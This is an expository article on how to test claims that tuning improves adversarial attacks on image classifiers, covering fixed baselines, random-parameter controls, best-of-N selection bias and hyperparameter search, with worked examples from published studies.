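# Fixed-baseline and random-parameter controls in adversarial attack studies

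## What a tuned attack claims and what the two controls test

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In a familiar case, a change too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. An attack is a procedure for making such inputs. Most attacks have settings that the user must choose, such as how far to move each pixel at a time, and many papers report that an attack is stronger when an optimisation procedure chooses them. Two controls test that claim. The fixed baseline is the same attack run with settings that stay fixed across inputs, and the random-parameter control is the attack run with settings drawn at random from a stated range.

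Attack papers have a poor record of fair comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks under common conditions and found that some could not beat established baselines. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, complain that each new attack is reported to beat its predecessors, but the models, settings and amount of computation differ from paper to paper. Tuning adds another difficulty, because a higher score shows that the tuned attack as a whole beats something else, while the paper usually claims that the optimiser caused the improvement.

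### Attacks and how researchers score them

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that $f$ misclassifies and that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the most common measure of distance, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, so a budget of 16/255 lets each pixel change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white. The budget is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that every evaluation state its threat model in advance.

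Attacks differ in their goals and in what the attacker knows about the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a label chosen beforehand. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A query attack doesn't use gradients. Instead, the attacker submits altered images and receives either a score for each class or only the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model they have full access to, without querying the target model, and then tries it on the target.

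Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For untargeted attacks, Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. Papers differ in how they treat images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation. Cinà and colleagues count these as successes at zero perturbation, whereas *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) removes them before the attack starts. If a model has 90% accuracy on clean images, an attack that does nothing has a 10% success rate under the first convention and 0% under the second.

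### One attack written out

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, is a standard transfer attack and short enough to show where the parameters sit. It starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$, and repeats two lines $T$ times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

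The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier is, and its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase it. The first line rescales that gradient and adds a fraction $\mu$ of the directions accumulated so far. The second line keeps only the sign of the result and moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction. Then $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the image back to within $\epsilon$ of the original.

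The attack parameters here are the step size $\alpha$, the number of steps $T$, the momentum $\mu$ and the choice of loss. Many variants add others, such as a random starting point, or a rotation or rescaling of the image before each gradient computation. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues use the common values $\epsilon$ = 16/255, $\alpha$ = 1.6/255 and $T$ = 10.

A single parameter can substantially change an attack's success rate. With $\mu = 0$, MI-FGSM becomes its predecessor, I-FGSM, so the benchmark by Wang and colleagues also tests the effect of momentum. Both versions fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, on more than 99% of images. On VGG-16, a different network, the success rate is 36.5% without momentum and 57.9% with it.

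### Why a larger budget is not tuning

Raising the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ makes the attacker's problem easier, whereas tuning a parameter such as $\alpha$ or $\mu$ is supposed to solve the same problem better, even though all three appear in the same formula. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 16/255 of it, so an attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can, and more. Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity test: if success ever falls as the budget rises, the attack is probably faulty. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) correctly separates the budget from tuning. It treats its choice of 4/255, where 16/255 is conventional, as a harder threat model, and then sets the number of steps separately for each type of attack to avoid underrating the rivals.

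The number of steps is an attack parameter, though increasing it takes more computation. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. More steps usually help against a white-box target, but they can hurt in transfer attacks because the example may fit the surrogate too closely. For this reason, *Seeking Flat Minima* runs momentum attacks for 10 steps and the others for 200.

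In attacks without a norm bound, it can be hard to separate the tuned parameters from the attack's budget. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) deforms an image by pulling three points on its border towards the centre, each by its own scale factor between 0.2 and 1. An optimiser picks the three factors for each image, and no $\epsilon$ limits the result, but the factors behave much like a budget. When Naderi and colleagues set all three to the same value, the accuracy of a ResNet-101 network on ImageNet photographs fell from 69.4% at a factor of 1 to 51.9% at 0.6 and 2.1% at 0.2. So comparing tuned with untuned factors is of little use unless both deform the image about equally.

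### Once for all inputs, or again for each

An attacker can choose a parameter once for all inputs, once per model, afresh for each input, or afresh at each step. The finer the choice, the more chances there are to find something that works. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this freedom in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. They ran their own attack and two established ones on every image, with up to eight settings and five repetitions, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each. Restricting the attacks to one setting reduced performance by about 4%, while restricting them to one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15–19%. Most of the loss therefore came from giving up the repetitions, which differ only in their random elements. Using the same setting on all models reduced performance by a further 16% for one of the established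 attacks, Carlini and Wagner's C&W, but caused no further loss for the new attack.

An attack that sets its parameters separately for each input gets many tries at each image, and those tries make it more likely to succeed even if the optimiser guiding them doesn't help.

### Three kinds of fixed baseline

The fixed baseline that takes the least effort is the library default, the value the software uses when nobody changes it. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of transfer and query attacks on defended models, ran most of its transfer attacks this way, with a step size of 2/255, 10 steps and momentum 1.0 under a budget of 4/255. Comparing a tuned attack with the default tests whether tuning improves on what a user would get without any effort.

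Tuning an attack can appear to help a lot or hardly at all, depending on which package's defaults serve as the baseline. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by optimality, where 100% means that the attack always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack in their benchmark. They tested several versions of APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size. On the CIFAR-10 image set, under the $\ell_1$ norm, the original code scored 90.9% and the version in the library ART scored 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original once, so ART's version used up its allowance of model evaluations early. On ImageNet, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the original scored 39.1% and the version in the library AdvLib scored 97%; the two use different loss functions by default. Carlini and colleagues add that existing defaults suit the defences on which people developed them and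 may fail against a new one.

Another kind of fixed baseline sets several parameters to the same value everywhere. Naderi and colleagues averaged the scale factors that the optimiser had found and applied that average to all three points in every image. The comparison shows whether letting the factors differ between points and between images helps when the average deformation is held constant. Some papers call this kind of baseline "uniform". This can be confusing, because random settings vary but are often drawn from a uniform probability distribution.

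The most demanding fixed baseline uses a tuned value. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that handle both images and text. Average success was 69.5% with 100 steps, 85.5% with 300, 82.5% with 400 and 84.5% with 500, and the study adopted 300 as its default. A method that chose the number of steps separately for each image would show a gain 16 points smaller over the 300-step baseline than over the 100-step one. The study chose this default based on success against the same six models it attacks, so the 300-step baseline was itself tuned on the test targets.

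Research on ordinary machine learning has a precise form of this point. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, define the tunability of an algorithm on dataset $j$ as

$$d^{(j)} = R^{(j)}(\theta^{*}) - R^{(j)}(\theta^{(j)*})$$

where $R^{(j)}$ is the expected error on that dataset, $\theta^{(j)*}$ the best setting for it, and $\theta^{*}$ a reference setting. The reference may be the software default or the single setting with the lowest average error over all datasets. By construction the latter has an average error no higher than the default's, so the measured value of tuning can only shrink when it serves as the reference. Sometimes little is left. Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, found across 59 datasets that leaving particular parameters at a well-chosen default was no worse than tuning them,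 and in some cases better than a short search.

An attack has to beat a tuned fixed value to show that one setting does not fit all inputs or models, because beating a library default may show only that the default was bad.

### Four kinds of random control

A fixed baseline cannot separate the effect of an intelligent search from the effect of trying many parameter settings. Separating them requires a random-parameter control, in which the attacker tries many settings drawn at random. The attacker may use the results to choose which draw to keep, but not to choose the next draw.

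| Version | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | Run the attack once with random settings | Do the tuned settings beat arbitrary ones? Luck can decide the answer. |
| Average over draws | Run many random settings and average the results | How good is a typical setting from this range? |
| Best of N per dataset | Run N random settings on all inputs and keep the one with the best overall result | Would blind trial and error have found one setting as good as the tuned one? |
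| Best of N per input | For each input, keep whichever of the N settings worked | Would blind trial and error have broken as many inputs as tuning each one? |

The two best-of-N versions can lie far apart. Suppose, as an invented case, that one setting breaks images 1 and 2 and another breaks images 3 and 4. The better setting for the dataset scores 50%, while choosing per image scores 100%. In general, with $s(\theta, x_i) = 1$ if setting $\theta$ breaks input $x_i$ and 0 otherwise,

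$$\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(\theta, x_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{\theta} s(\theta, x_i).$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-input figure when testing a defence, because a defence fails if any permitted attack succeeds. A control for a tuned attack must allow the same freedom of choice as the tuning and assume the same attacker knowledge. Choosing per input requires checking whether an attempt worked, which a white-box attacker can do but a transfer attacker without queries cannot.

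Every random control also depends on the range and distribution of the draws. Yao and colleagues, who built a tool that searches for strong attacks, list both for each parameter. For projected gradient descent, a close relative of I-FGSM, the relative step size ranges from 1/1000 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. About a third of draws from that distribution exceed 0.1. With a uniform distribution over the same range, about 90% would exceed 0.1, and the "typical setting" would be a different attack.

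Naderi and colleagues ran a random control beside their fixed baseline, but which of the two was stronger differed between their main table and a smaller test. Across the 12 pairs of dataset and model in the main table, robust accuracy averaged 32.6% for the fixed baseline, 25.3% for random factors and 12.1% for tuned ones, so random factors look stronger than the fixed value. For that table, they filled the empty space around a deformed image with black pixels. In the smaller test, on five pairs, they extended the border pixels instead, and random factors were weaker than the fixed baseline every time. Unequal deformation may explain part of the discrepancy. Uniform draws between 0.2 and 1 would average 0.6, while the fixed baselines for ImageNet in the main table used averages of 0.66 to 0.79 and so deformed the images less. At least one entry in the main table is also doubtful, because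 the fixed baseline for handwritten digits, at a stated factor of 0.60, has exactly the accuracy that another table gives for 0.2.

A random-parameter control runs the same gradient attack but randomises the settings that someone claims to have tuned. It differs from an attack with random noise, which doesn't use the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend adding 10,000 or more random noise patterns to each image to check that a gradient attack is working at all.

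### Dividing the lead into three parts

Let $F$ be the success rate of the fixed baseline, $\bar{R}$ the average over random settings, $B_N$ the best of $N$ random settings, and $T$ the tuned result (no longer the number of steps). Then

$$T - F = \underbrace{(\bar{R} - F)}_{\text{variation}} + \underbrace{(B_N - \bar{R})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(T - B_N)}_{\text{guided search}}.$$

The equation is true by arithmetic, since the middle terms cancel. With robust accuracy in place of success rate, all the signs flip.

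In an invented example, the fixed baseline succeeds on 60% of images, random settings average 64%, the best of 50 random settings reaches 69%, and the tuned attack reaches 70%. The tuned attack leads the fixed baseline by 10 percentage points, of which four come from randomising the settings, five from picking the best of 50, and one from the search. A comparison with only the fixed baseline would attribute all ten points to the optimiser, and adding the random average would still leave six attributed to it. Studies of learned image transformations report enough numbers to attempt this division on real attacks.

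What a gain from variation means depends on how often the attack draws a new setting. If it draws one for every image or every step, the variety itself may help, for instance because a perturbation that survives many transformations of the image also survives a change of model. If each run uses one draw throughout, there is no variety within a run, and a positive gain means only that the fixed value was worse than a typical one. The gain can also be negative. If the fixed baseline in the example used a well-chosen value and reached 66% instead of 60%, the lead would shrink to four points: minus two from variation, five from selection and one from search. Changing the fixed baseline affects only the variation term, since the other two don't include $F$.

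How the rest of the lead divides between selection and search depends on $N$, because the best of many draws tends to be high by chance alone. If the tuned attack is compared with the best of five draws instead of 50, the search will usually appear to contribute more. The fair $N$ is the one that uses as much computation as the tuning did. An optimiser that evaluates 64 candidate settings on 100 images should be compared with 64 random settings on the same 100 images. Cinà and colleagues point out that counting the steps of each attack is not enough, since some attacks restart several times or tune a parameter within each run. They instead count every forward and backward pass through the model and cap the total at 2,000 for each image. The optimiser and the random control must also choose settings at the same level. If the optimiser picks settings per image and the random control keeps one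 setting for the whole dataset, part of the gain from selection is attributed to search.

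## What probability theory predicts for random settings

Before running an attack, one can use probability theory to estimate roughly how strong the best of $N$ random settings should be. The calculation depends on whether one setting serves the whole dataset or settings are chosen separately for each input.

### How many draws it takes to find a good setting

Let $q$ be the share of random draws that count as good, for example the best 5%. One draw misses them with probability $1-q$. The draws are independent, so all $N$ miss with probability $(1-q)^N$, and the chance that at least one is good is

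$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

With $q$ = 5% and $N$ = 60, the chance that at least one random draw lands in the best 5% of settings is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. For the same chance at a smaller $q$, the attacker needs roughly $3/q$ draws, or about 300 for the best 1% of settings and 3,000 for the best 0.1%.

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so 60 draws are as likely to include one of the best 5% of settings for an attack with twenty parameters as for an attack with two. On average, the best of 60 draws ranks at about the top 1.6% of settings. An optimiser that evaluates 60 settings for a dataset has to do better than that to show a gain from guided search.

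A high rank does not guarantee a high success rate, though. Suppose one narrow region of settings breaks 90% of images and all other settings break 60%. If that region takes up 0.1% of the range, 60 random draws have only a 6% chance of hitting it, and a setting in the top 5% will usually break only 60% of images. An optimiser that reliably found the region would have a real advantage of 30 percentage points over most random searches.

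The share $q$ also depends on how the user draws the settings. Suppose that only values between 0.01 and 0.03 work well in Yao and colleagues' range of relative step sizes (1/1000 to 1). A draw on their logarithmic scale has a 16% chance of landing there, and a uniform draw has a 2% chance. The probability that ten draws include at least one good value is then 82% on the logarithmic scale and 18% with uniform draws.

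### When only a few parameters matter

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why random draws often do well. They compared random search for a learning algorithm's settings, such as a neural network's learning rate, with grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. If an algorithm has two parameters and only one matters, a grid of nine trials tests three values of that parameter, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values. Each further irrelevant parameter multiplies the size of the grid, but random search needs no extra trials.

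They checked this in a simulation by hiding a target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Random search finds such a target within $T$ trials with probability $1-0.99^T$, whatever its shape. Some grids did better than random search when the target was a cube, but all of them did worse when it was long in some directions and thin in others, so that only some parameters had to be right.

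Real neural networks behaved like the second case. On eight sets of small images, with seven parameters to choose, eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. A statistical model of the results suggested that between one and four parameters mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important parameters differed between datasets, so no single grid would have worked well for all of them. On the easiest dataset, four or eight trials often did as well as much larger experiments. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that between an eighth and a quarter of the search space gave the best performance on that dataset, and that it was hard to imagine any optimiser doing much better.

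Widening the range to include several ways of preprocessing the images raised the number of trials random search needed to beat the grid consistently from eight to 32, because many of the new options made results worse. With 64 trials or more, however, random search found better settings than the narrower range contained.

Random search did worse on deep belief networks, an older type of neural network that had up to 32 parameters in these experiments. Experts had tuned them by hand with the help of grids, using 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better model than the experts had on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three (the paper's abstract counts only seven datasets). Results still varied a lot between random searches of 64 trials, which suggests that the regions of good settings were small. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*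 (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) had also found random search unreliable for these networks, while two guided methods found significantly better settings than any previously reported.

By analogy, guided search should help little for an attack like MI-FGSM, which has only four parameters. It should help more when many choices must be right together, as when an attack chains several image transformations, each with its own strength. The analogy is only a guide, because the good settings for a four-parameter attack can still occupy a very small region.

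Because random trials are independent, researchers can split one large run into groups to see what smaller runs would have found. Bergstra and Bengio, for example, split 256 trials into 32 experiments of eight and plotted the best result of each. The same regrouping would show how the best-of-$N$ control for an attack improves with $N$, and how much its result still varies by chance at each $N$.

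### Many attempts on the same input

When the attacker chooses settings separately for each input, what matters is how often random settings break that particular input. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt does so. An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula, but $q$ describes settings for a whole dataset, and $p$ usually differs from one input to the next. The success rate over a dataset is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$ over all inputs $i$, so it depends on the spread of the $p_i$ as well as their mean. In the three invented datasets below, a single random attempt breaks 20% of inputs on average.

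| How vulnerable the inputs are | $K$ = 1 | $K$ = 5 | $K$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth always fall, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half fall with probability 0.39, half with probability 0.01 | 20% | 48% | 70% |
| Every input falls with probability 0.2 | 20% | 67% | almost 100% |

With 50 attempts, the same 20% average can thus lead to anything from 20% to almost 100%. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives only an upper limit, which the attack reaches when all inputs are equally vulnerable. As the number of attempts grows, the inputs with the smallest $p$ come to decide the result, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed for repeated sampling of language models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

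The table also shows how much an optimiser could improve on random search. In the first dataset, an optimiser confined to the same range could gain nothing, because no setting in that range breaks the remaining four fifths of the inputs. In the last dataset, it could gain almost nothing, because random search already breaks nearly every input. In the middle dataset, random search misses 30% of the inputs although each has settings that would break it, so an optimiser could gain up to 30 percentage points.

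A paper that reports only the average success of random settings therefore does not show how strong the per-input control would be. If a tuned attack tries 50 settings on each image and breaks 95% of the images, while random settings average 20%, the optimiser may have done much better than 50 random attempts per image, or it may have done worse. Determining which requires a record of which random settings broke which images.

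### Why the best score is too high

Choosing one setting for a whole dataset requires a score for each candidate, and every score contains some luck. Suppose that 100 settings are equally strong and would each break exactly 50% of images in the long run. A researcher scores each of them on 1,000 images. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

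or 1.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 such scores lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the best setting appears to break about 54% of images. In the terms of the earlier division, the researcher would report a gain from selection of four points when the true gain is zero.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) states that the best-scoring of $N$ equally good candidates looks better than it is by $\sigma m_N$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $m_N$ rises slowly, from about 1.2 for five candidates to 2.2 for 50 and 2.5 for 100. In the example, the strength of the best setting would be overestimated by 1.8 points with five settings and 3.6 points with 50.

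If the settings really differ in strength, part of the winner's lead is real and the overstatement shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. With $\lambda$ at 75%, the four-point overstatement falls to two points. The bias affects the reported score more than the choice of setting. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, explains why picking the option with the highest estimate should still work well even though the estimate is too high.

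A similar problem affects a tuner that tests one change at a time and keeps each one that raises the measured score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example that applies directly here. If a change truly lowers the success rate by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, the tuner accepts the change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a point.

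#### Shared images make the bias smaller

The four-point figure assumes independent errors, but researchers normally score all settings on the same images. If the sample contains many easy images, every setting scores too high, which does not help one setting beat another. Luck can put one setting ahead only through images on which some settings succeed and others fail.

In the example, suppose 40% of images are broken by every setting, 40% are broken by none, and each setting has a one-half probability of breaking each of the remaining 20%. Each setting still breaks 50% of images in the long run. But the part of the error that differs between settings now has a standard deviation of 0.7 points instead of 1.6, and the best of 100 settings appears only about 1.8 points stronger than it is.

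Models in common use agree this much or nearly this much. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By the reasoning above, this much agreement would reduce the selection bias by roughly a third. CIFAR-10 models from a large random search over training settings were also very similar to each other. Variants of one attack against one model probably agree at least as often, though these experiments did not test attacks.

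Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in their own tool for automatically choosing and configuring a prediction model. The tool scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. A calculation that assumed independent errors predicted an average inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured inflation was 0.27. They attribute the difference to the shared test data. Their approximation also overstates the expected maximum, giving 2.72 standard errors for 40 candidates when the exact figure is about 2.16. Real differences between the candidates would shrink the bias further.

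Even this small bias changed who won some of the contests, because many were very close. Their tool beat both competitors on 37.5% of 104 datasets when it chose its model on the test data, and on 32.7% when it chose on separate data, with nothing else changed. Unequal computation distorted the comparison more. Under a nominal limit of 60 seconds, the tool used a median of 120 seconds, while one competitor used 62.

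#### Held-out data remove it

A researcher can remove the bias by choosing the setting on one set of images and scoring it on another. The luck that made a setting win on the first set does not affect its score on the second, so the winner in the example would score 50% on average. That score still has a standard error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the paper claims that the setting also works against other models, the test must include models that were not used to choose it.

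Splitting the data leaves fewer images for each job. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce this problem by splitting the data many times. They first fix the list of candidates using separate data. In each split, they use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to obtain the scores, then average the results over all splits.

No correction is necessary when the attacker chooses settings separately for each image and can check the results on the model under attack. If one of 50 settings fools the model, the attack on that image has succeeded. The bias returns when the attacker uses those results to predict which settings will work on new images or against another model.

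### How the choice of range can decide the winner

Even with held-out data and equal computation, researchers can conclude that method A beats method B after searching one range of settings, and the opposite after searching another. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*.

The main demonstration compares three ways of training a neural network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. The heavy-ball method adds momentum, much as MI-FGSM does. Adam also uses momentum, and divides each weight's adjustment by a measure of that weight's recent gradients plus a small constant, $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the perturbation budget).

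Cooper and colleagues trained the network VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the learning rate but left Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default. Adam performed worse than the other two optimizers. Then they tuned $\epsilon$ as well, allowing very large values, and all three performed about equally. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradient measure it is added to, every weight's update is divided by nearly the same number, and Adam effectively becomes the heavy-ball method, one of the two optimizers it was compared with. Both sets of results were statistically clear, so a significance test would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the range of $\epsilon$ searched.

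A second example, which needed no new parameter, compared heavy ball with Nesterov's method, a close relative, for training a language model. Nesterov's method won when the search covered learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball won when the search covered only 10, 20, 30 and 40, all of which were in the first list.

A random-parameter control for an attack can mislead if the range of settings is poorly chosen. If the researcher draws step sizes from a narrow band around the tuned value, random settings will look almost as good as tuned ones, because the choice of band already relies on the tuning result. If the range consists mostly of useless values, the tuned attack will easily outperform the control.

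#### A defence and its limits

To make the problem precise, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon may run searches with any permitted range and any random seed, and may throw away results it doesn't like, but it has limited time. Let $C$ be a conclusion such as "SGD beats Adam". Write $\mathcal{B}C$ for "the researcher concludes $C$", and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can reliably bring this about in an expected time of at most $t$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

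$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}C \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg C),$$

which means that if the demon can get the researcher to accept $C$ within that time, it must not be able to get the researcher to accept the opposite of $C$ instead. At most one of the two may be within its reach.

A sceptical researcher can always meet this condition in principle by accepting $C$ only if the results support it and the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite in time $t$. The demon cannot make this researcher accept both $C$ and its opposite, because accepting $C$ requires that the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite, while accepting the opposite requires those results. In practice, though, it is hard to check what the demon could have done.

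Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a version based on random search. The researcher runs $G$ groups of $N$ random trials, draws a conclusion from each group separately, and accepts a conclusion only if all groups agree. A demon that needs one lucky group can keep trying until it gets one, but getting $G$ lucky groups in the same run is much harder. They prove that the procedure is safe if

$$G \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma N}}{N}},$$

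where $t$ is the demon's time, counted in trials, and $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ. No set of settings may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another.

The number of groups needed grows only with the square root of $t$, so an honest researcher can defend against a demon with much more computing power, but it also grows exponentially with $\gamma N$. If the demon has a million trials, the groups have 50 trials each, and there is only one permitted distribution ($\gamma = 0$), 142 groups are enough, or about 7,100 trials. With $\gamma = 0.1$, which lets probabilities differ by about 10%, the researcher needs some 1,700 groups and 86,000 trials. With $\gamma = 1$, the number of groups rises to about ten trillion.

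The limit on $\gamma$ also excludes the case that motivated the work, the choice between fixing Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default and drawing it from a continuous range. These two searches differ by an infinite factor, because the first always picks a value that the second has zero probability of picking. For attacks, the theorem would also not cover a choice between two ranges of step size that don't overlap.

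Cooper and colleagues relaxed the defence when they tried it on the three training methods. They ran 200 random trials for each method, repeatedly drew samples of 11, and let the majority in each sample decide. Because this version does not require unanimity, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. Of 10,000 samples, about 79% went against the claim that SGD beats Adam and 83% against the claim that heavy ball beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject both claims. One who requires 80% would reject only the claim about heavy ball, and one who requires 90% would reach no conclusion about either.

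Cooper and colleagues stress that the guarantee rules out contradictory conclusions but does not establish which method is really better. They advise stating how the range was chosen and extending it until performance starts to fall. For an attack's step size, that means including values small enough and large enough to weaken the attack, so that the best value is not at the edge of the range.

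## Attacks whose best setting can be computed

For most attacks, nobody knows how strong an attack the best permitted setting would give. If a tuned attack and a random search reach the same success rate, both may have found the best setting or both may have missed it. Researchers can tell which for a few attacks, either because the attack has so few parameters that a computer can try settings across the whole range, or because the system it acts on is simple enough to solve mathematically. These attacks give the cleanest evidence about tuning because researchers can measure how far each search fell short of the optimum.

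The optimum also limits how much guided search can gain over random search. Let $O$ be the success rate when the attacker uses the best setting for each input, and let $B_N$ be the success rate with the best of $N$ random settings. An optimiser choosing from the same range can beat $B_N$ by at most $O - B_N$.

### Rotating and shifting images

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attack that only rotates and shifts an image. Its three parameters are the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. These limits serve as the perturbation budget and keep the image recognisable to a person.

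They searched this range in three ways. The grid search tried 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 775 combinations per image, and succeeded if any of them fooled the model. The "worst-of-10" attack drew ten random settings for each image and kept the most harmful one, so it is a best-of-$N$ control for each input. The gradient attack started from a random setting and took 200 steps in the direction that increased the model's error, with each step covering 1% of a parameter's range. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained models.

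| Dataset | No change | One random setting | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst of 10 random | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws were a stronger attack than 200 gradient steps on every dataset, and against all 13 models in the full comparison, including those trained to resist the attack. The gradient attack used about 400 passes through the model per image, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass, while the random attack used ten. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack was no stronger than a single random setting, give or take two points, even though it started from a random setting.

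Ten random draws achieved 81% of the grid's fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST, while the gradient attack achieved between 27% and 33%. After ten draws, a perfect optimiser choosing among the grid's settings could have lowered accuracy by a further 17 points on CIFAR-10, 16 on ImageNet and 47 on MNIST. Guided search could therefore have improved a lot on random draws on MNIST, but the gradient attack did not. The grid's lead over the ten draws does not show that an orderly search beats a random one, because the grid tried 775 settings and Engstrom and colleagues did not report results for 775 random draws.

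MNIST was harder for random search partly because it had to find the right shift and rotation together. In the grid search, shifts alone lowered accuracy by 10 points and rotations alone by 28, but the two combined lowered it by 73.

### Why a few random draws beat the gradient

The gradient shows which small change in angle or shift would raise the model's error fastest. An attack that follows it stops at the nearest peak in the error. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error for individual images and found many peaks far below the highest error. MNIST images had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fool a model also fall in separate bands, so a model may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it again further on. A random draw can land in any of these bands, but a gradient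 attack must cross the gaps to move from one band to another.

Gradient attacks work well when they change pixels directly, because the local maxima of the loss have similar values and it matters little which one the attack reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the small number of parameters. An attack that can adjust thousands of pixels can probably still find a direction that increases the loss at most points, but an attack with three parameters soon can't. Their gradient attack also started from only one point per image. If it had started from ten random settings and kept the worst result from any step, including the starting points, it would have done at least as much damage as ten random draws. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single gradient run than against gradient attacks in general.

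Random draws succeed quickly on images that many settings can break. Most images in the study failed at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority failed at 20% or more of them. Ten independent draws have an 89% chance of breaking an image that fails at 20% of settings, but only a 10% chance of breaking one that fails at 1%. After ten draws, the measured accuracy was 73% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet. If all images were equally vulnerable, the results for one random setting would predict 55% on MNIST and about 1% on the other two. The measured accuracies were higher because the surviving images had few or no settings that could break them.

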